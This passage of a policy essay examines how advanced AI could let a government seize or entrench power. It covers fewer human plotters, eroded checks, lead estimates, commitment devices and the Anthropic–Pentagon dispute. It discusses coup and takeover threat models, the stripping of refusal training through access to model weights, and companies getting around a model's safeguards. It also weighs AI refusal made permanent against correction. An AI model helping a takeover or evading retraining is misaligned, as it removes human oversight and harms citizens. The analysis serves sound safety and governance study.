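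Even partial automation could weaken this check. Suppose a plot requires 100 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI reduces the number of people to ten, the chance rises to about 60 per cent. Real plotters choose people they trust, so 0.6 per cent is probably too low, but smaller groups are still much better at keeping secrets.

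A ruler who needed fewer people would also have less reason to share power with them. Von Knebel reviewed research on why elites gave ordinary people the vote and found three main explanations: growing equality made elections less threatening to the rich, states needed citizens to fight in and pay for wars, and employers needed educated workers. Automation could weaken all three. The exchange of votes for military service would disappear first if machines did most of the fighting, though governments might still need taxes.

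The evidence for these explanations is limited. Modern democracies are few and recent, and many of the conditions that might have produced them appeared at the same time. Von Knebel also leaves out most democracies that began in revolutions, which may exaggerate the importance of elites' calculations. He finds little support for another popular theory, that armed citizens keep governments democratic.

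People can also keep their rights after they stop being economically useful. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and almost no fighting, yet governments rarely cut their benefits, because they vote. This counts against the claim that elites would abandon everyone else as soon as machines could do the work. But pensioners live among working relatives who expect to be old one day, and the state still depends on those relatives. If hardly anyone worked, only law, habit and the willingness of those in control to accept defeat would protect the right to vote.

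### Years instead of generations

Political change could also come much faster than it did in Rome. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI systems doing research could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the past hundred years happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would fall three months after the Manhattan Project began, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. Robert Kennedy later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the president and his advisers would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

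If AI made technology advance ten times faster, elections would not speed up to match. A four-year presidential term would contain forty years of technological change at today's pace, and a three-year lawsuit would contain thirty. The 119 years between the fall of Carthage and the start of Augustus's reign would correspond to about twelve years. Voters who noticed a dangerous concentration of power might get only one or two chances to remove the people responsible.

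However, more time does not guarantee reform, so speed is most dangerous to a republic that would have used the time to correct its mistakes. The Romans had almost forty years between Sulla's first march on Rome and Caesar's invasion of Italy, and the Senate still did not provide for discharged soldiers.

### Rivals, copying and the need for human help

Several readers of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* replied that it makes a takeover sound too easy. One pointed out that dozens of companies and governments are developing AI at the same time, which makes a messy struggle more likely than a monopoly. Competition between American companies could protect democracy, much as Rome's paired consuls checked each other, as long as no company could overpower the rest. That protection would end if the government merged the companies into a single project, as some supporters of an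 AI race have proposed.

Copying also makes a monopoly less likely, as Forethought argues. But it does less to protect citizens from their own rulers than to protect countries from each other. If every government had equally good AI, none would dominate the world, but each could still replace its soldiers and officials with AI. Citizens would benefit from copying only if they, their courts and their local governments also had AI they could use.

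Another reply is that data centres still need electricity, repairs and staff from the country around them. Chip production is especially hard to seize by force because it depends on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and elsewhere. This is a strong objection to predictions of a sudden coup in the next few years. It becomes weaker as robots learn to build and repair things, and plant workers could lose their leverage gradually, without noticing when it went.

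Insiders might also defect or reveal the plan. The imagined head of DARPA would need his colleagues to stay loyal, and illegal seizures of power often fail because someone inside refuses to take part. This protection weakens as the project needs fewer people.

The same reader pointed out that nuclear weapons also gave a few people enormous power without making free countries totalitarian, which is a good reason to avoid confident predictions. But nuclear weapons can't police a country or collect its taxes. President Truman had hundreds of atomic bombs in 1952, and they were no help when the Supreme Court ordered him to return the steel mills he had seized. A president with AI that could run the mills, staff the ministries and guard the buildings would be in a much stronger position to defy the Court.

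American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq are weaker evidence about a takeover at home than about conquest abroad. In those wars, the Americans tried to govern foreign societies with too few people who understood those societies or wanted to help. The leader of a coup in Washington would start with a working state, a familiar language and records on nearly everyone.

### Where the AI lead stands

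The United States leads China in AI by months. CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the best American models. Chan, an expert on Chinese technology who testified to a House committee that month, put the lag at several months or more. He added that Chinese policymakers are less interested in reaching human-level AI than in spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government.

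The gap then seemed to shrink. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi cost 40 per cent less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship model until June, and ranked above it in a popular comparison of written answers. Moonshot planned to let anyone download a full copy of the model and run it on their own computers.

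Kimi did less well on harder tests. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was far behind at exploiting software flaws, although CAISI based its preliminary score on a single set of 41 tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. An American official has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. If he is right, part of China's progress depends on access that American companies could restrict.

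Later reports disagree about whether the American lead is shrinking. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent in October, the smallest on record. A gap of a few percentage points can still be large, since a model that gets 95 answers out of 100 right makes two and a half times as many mistakes as one that gets 98. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and measures against distillation. Most of these comparisons cover only publicly released models. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April, so the real American lead may be longer.

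These estimates are all well below the three years in Amodei's comparison, and even the 12 months at the lower end of Anthropic's target. But the importance of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If AI made research ten times faster, a rival eight months behind would lack advances that take almost seven years at today's pace.

The lead is also narrow inside the United States, where Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described OpenAI in June as close to the front. While several companies remain close together, none has the sole control that a takeover by one company would require. But a president who could give orders to all of them would not need any one company to pull ahead.

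## Which limits could bind a state with a decisive lead

A president who could give orders to every AI company would be hard to restrain with laws that the president's own officials enforce. Limits that Americans set before winning a decisive lead will hold afterwards only if someone other than those officials can enforce them, or if the limits take away the means of abusing the lead.

### Why promises weaken as power grows

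In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not destroy them as independent states if AI gave it the power to. They worry that a frightened rival might otherwise attack first. They discuss costly signals, which use expense or the threat of a penalty to make a promise more believable, and foreclosure guarantees, which make breaking the promise very difficult or impossible.

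In the simplest model, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival must either attack now or trust it. Only the leading state knows whether it is aggressive. It promises restraint and would lose an amount *m* if it broke the promise, for example through damage to its reputation. An aggressive state that would gain *V* from domination keeps its promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. Suppose breaking the promise would cost $2 trillion. An aggressive state that stood to gain $1 trillion would keep it, but if better AI raised the gain to $20 trillion, the same state would break it. The rival can work this out in advance, so it has little reason to trust the promise today.

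Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Spending money to look peaceful does not solve it, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it will spend the money too. The penalty may also shrink as the gain grows, because a state that has outgrown all the others has less to fear from their disapproval.

Promises to citizens have the same weakness. A president who tries to stay in office illegally risks impeachment and prison, but one who succeeds controls the people who would impose those penalties. Sulla risked everything when he marched on Rome in 88 BC, but after he won, he had his opponents declared outlaws.

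A state's aims can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. New officials replace old ones, and those who stay may want more once domination is within reach. Since nobody has ever held such power, a record of moderation is weak evidence of how anyone would use it. A twelve-year lead would span at least two American presidents, and the second might not feel bound by the first one's assurances.

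Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage. Such rivals may need only modest reassurance, and only until they catch up. Citizens need protection for much longer, because they will still live under their government after it loses its lead over other states.

### Measures for rivals that might also protect citizens

A foreclosure guarantee could rely on AI that lacks dangerous abilities or refuses to use them. Removing the abilities is hard to do without making AI much less useful, because a system that is good at science could help invent a weapon that works without AI. Rivals would also need to know that no secret system existed, which might require tracking computer chips throughout the United States.

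Some other proposals are deliberately speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or that shut down inside a forbidden area. It could arrange for its military data centres to lose power automatically after it launched a first strike.

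| Measure | Effect on foreign rivals | Protection for citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and diplomacy | Some evidence of current intentions | Very little |
| AI trained to respect other states' independence | It might refuse to help conquer them | None, unless its rules also cover attacks on the constitution |
| Chips kept abroad | The host could punish an attack | Only if the agreement covers a coup, which a foreign government would then have to judge |
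| Weapons that shut down in certain places | Rivals' territory could be off limits | Useful if American territory is also off limits, but no help against surveillance |
| Fuller reports to Congress on secret weapons | Small | Useful, if Congress acts on them |
| A vote in Congress before any first strike | Moderate | Small, because it concerns attacks abroad |

Better reporting to Congress is the most conventional of these measures and probably the most useful at home. The defence secretary can currently limit information about some secret programmes to a few leaders and staff of the relevant committees. Patell and Guest suggest ending this exception for weapons that AI helped to develop. They also propose tighter rules for covert action, because a president can sometimes tell only eight members of Congress about an operation and renew that restriction indefinitely. However, the law defines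 covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad, so tighter rules would do little about secret operations against Americans.

Old legal definitions could also fail to cover AI attacks. One bill to replace the War Powers Resolution, which presidents have often avoided, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI attack might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

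### Amodei's safeguards and who would enforce them

Amodei proposes four safeguards that deal directly with power at home. The most ambitious would make autonomous weapons and the systems that coordinate them subject to court orders, legislation and senior human officers. A legal panel or the courts might hold an "off switch". Developers might also train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate oversight.

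American courts normally depend on the executive to carry out their orders, and even the federal marshals belong to the Justice Department. A judge with a switch that disabled the military's weapons would not need the marshals to stop their use. But the armed forces would maintain the weapons, so a president could order engineers to disconnect the switch, or buy weapons without one. Officers would also object that an enemy might steal the codes for the switch, or that a judge might disarm troops in the middle of a battle.

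A switch would be harder to evade if the weapons stopped working unless Congress regularly renewed permission to use them. A president who wanted to misuse them would then need Congress to grant that permission, not just fail to object. Parliament controlled the British army in a similar way after 1689. But Congress often fails to pass a budget on time, and it could disarm the country by accident if it missed a renewal.

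Amodei would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already restricts the use of soldiers to enforce the law, but the Insurrection Act lets a president send them against a rebellion. A ban with the same exception would be weakest when citizens most needed it. It would also be hard to enforce against a president, who oversees federal prosecutors and can pardon federal crimes. Soldiers might have refused to fire, but the weapons would have replaced them. Forbidding domestic agencies from owning such weapons would be safer, because legislators and reporters might notice a purchase before anyone used them.

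His third proposal concerns data that Americans share with private companies. Government agencies can buy this data and analyse it in bulk, and they could use AI to infer intimate details of everyone's life from it. A ban on buying the data would be hard to enforce because people rarely learn that an agency has bought their records. A ban on selling it would be easier to enforce, since state attorneys general or private citizens could sue the sellers even if the Justice Department did nothing. Neither ban would cover data that the government collects itself.

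Finally, Amodei wants anyone facing a prosecution, regulatory case or similar action to have AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them. Judges could enforce this by refusing to proceed until the government complied, much as they can overturn a conviction if a poor defendant had no lawyer. That makes this limit the easiest of the four to enforce while courts still work. But it would not help people the government detained without going to court, and agencies might conceal how capable their AI was.

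Amodei thinks companies need checks too. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. But voters don't choose its trustees, so it can't replace public oversight.

### AI that refuses to help a coup

If AI replaces soldiers and officials, developers could try to make it refuse illegal orders, as many French conscripts did during the 1961 Algiers putsch. Such an AI would not help anyone cancel an election or illegally arrest legislators, even if a president ordered it to.

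Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. Patell and Guest point out that users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply undo its training to refuse. A government with its own copy of the weights could do this before attempting a coup. And if AI systems help to build their successors, each generation would have to pass on the tendency to refuse to the next.

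The AI would also have to decide which side was acting lawfully. An AI trained to obey legitimate authority might have struggled with Sulla's first march on Rome, since he was an elected consul. Human soldiers make their own decisions, so a general who deceives some of them may fail with others. If a thousand drones run the same model, an argument that persuades one will probably persuade them all.

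Even if an AI were very accurate at refusing illegal military orders, most of its refusals would be mistakes, because coups are rare. Suppose it handles a million orders a year, ten of them part of a coup, and refuses 99 per cent of the illegal orders and 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones. It would then refuse about 1,000 lawful orders and ten illegal ones. Commanders would soon demand a way to overrule the AI, and a plotter would start by using that override.

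Making the refusal permanent would remove that weakness, but it would also prevent anyone from overruling or retraining a system that had misunderstood the law or learned a harmful goal. Patell and Guest note that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI's goals essential for preventing accidents. The same method could also lock in bad principles. For example, a ruling party could use it to build AI that permanently refused to help the opposition.

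A better design would be an AI that refuses to take part in a coup but still lets authorised people shut it down or retrain it. Its value would depend on who was authorised. If the president alone could order retraining, the refusal would offer little protection. If retraining needed the consent of the developer, a court and a congressional committee, a plotter would have to win over all three, while honest officials could still correct mistakes, though more slowly. Patell and Guest suggest similar but milder rules, such as audits whenever officials remove a guarantee and a public process for changing the written principles an AI should follow.

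An AI model's refusal to help plotters could be useful even if they can eventually remove it. Retraining a large model takes time and skilled people, and one of those people might report the plot.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

AI companies can also refuse government demands, as Anthropic did in 2026. That January the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). President Trump then told federal agencies to stop working with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk.

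Hegseth used two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts, as Anthropic's (2026) Washington court brief shows. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. According to MeriTalk, she accepted the company's claims under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the Fifth, which requires fair procedure. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic while calling it a threat.

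The Washington court seemed less sympathetic to Anthropic. Two of its three judges questioned in May whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk in September. The Pentagon was not necessarily defying Lin, because her ruling did not settle the other designation.

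The government argues that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools. In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin describes the government's position that the department, not a private company, must judge what its AI can safely do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) adds that a company may refuse the government's business but should not keep control over lawful uses of a system that a military mission depends on. These are reasonable objections to relying on companies as a constitutional check, but they don't justify punishing a company for its views. Thayer himself agrees that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

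Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. One company's refusal therefore may not prevent a misuse of AI for long unless its competitors also refuse.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block AI the agencies depend on. They must also buy from several suppliers and, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They can make exceptions for up to a year.

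The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech. But it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying these rules, and creates no right to sue if they don't. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that accountability stays within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays only lip service to civil liberties. The rules could still help honest officers resist an illegal order, but everyone in charge of enforcing them ultimately answers to the president.

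An off switch held by a court might be compatible with the memorandum, because a court is not a company. Built-in refusal would be harder to preserve, because the memorandum requires AI to be "steerable", meaning people can shape its behaviour towards given objectives. A government able to do that could probably train the refusal away.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The government has also gained influence over which models the public can use. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to share their most capable models with the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Lawfare. The order says it does not authorise compulsory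 licensing, and Just Security argued that a licensing system would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, a power it already had, to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, even Anthropic's own employees. In response, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The government had a serious reason to worry, because Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave users the full hacking ability of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

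Fortune (2026) reported that the department let a small group of approved users return to Mythos 5 two weeks after the order. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The commerce secretary said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). By then OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after the government agreed in July.

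Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress calls this a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. They are probably right, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. But one order and one request are limited evidence of a permanent system.

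Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, that the government had still not published the framework it designed under the June order. Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments. Conner had earlier warned that a president could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. He had no evidence that this had happened, but without published rules, courts and voters would struggle to detect such favouritism.

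Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. Amodei proposes a blocking power that would cover only four specified types of risk and include protections against political favouritism. A court could then judge the government's decision against those limits.

Conner wants Congress to require disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override whenever the government restricts a model. An override might be weak, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. If restrictions instead expired after 60 days unless Congress extended them, and the president could not simply reissue them, a company that had angered the White House could get its model back without two-thirds of both houses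 voting to override a veto.
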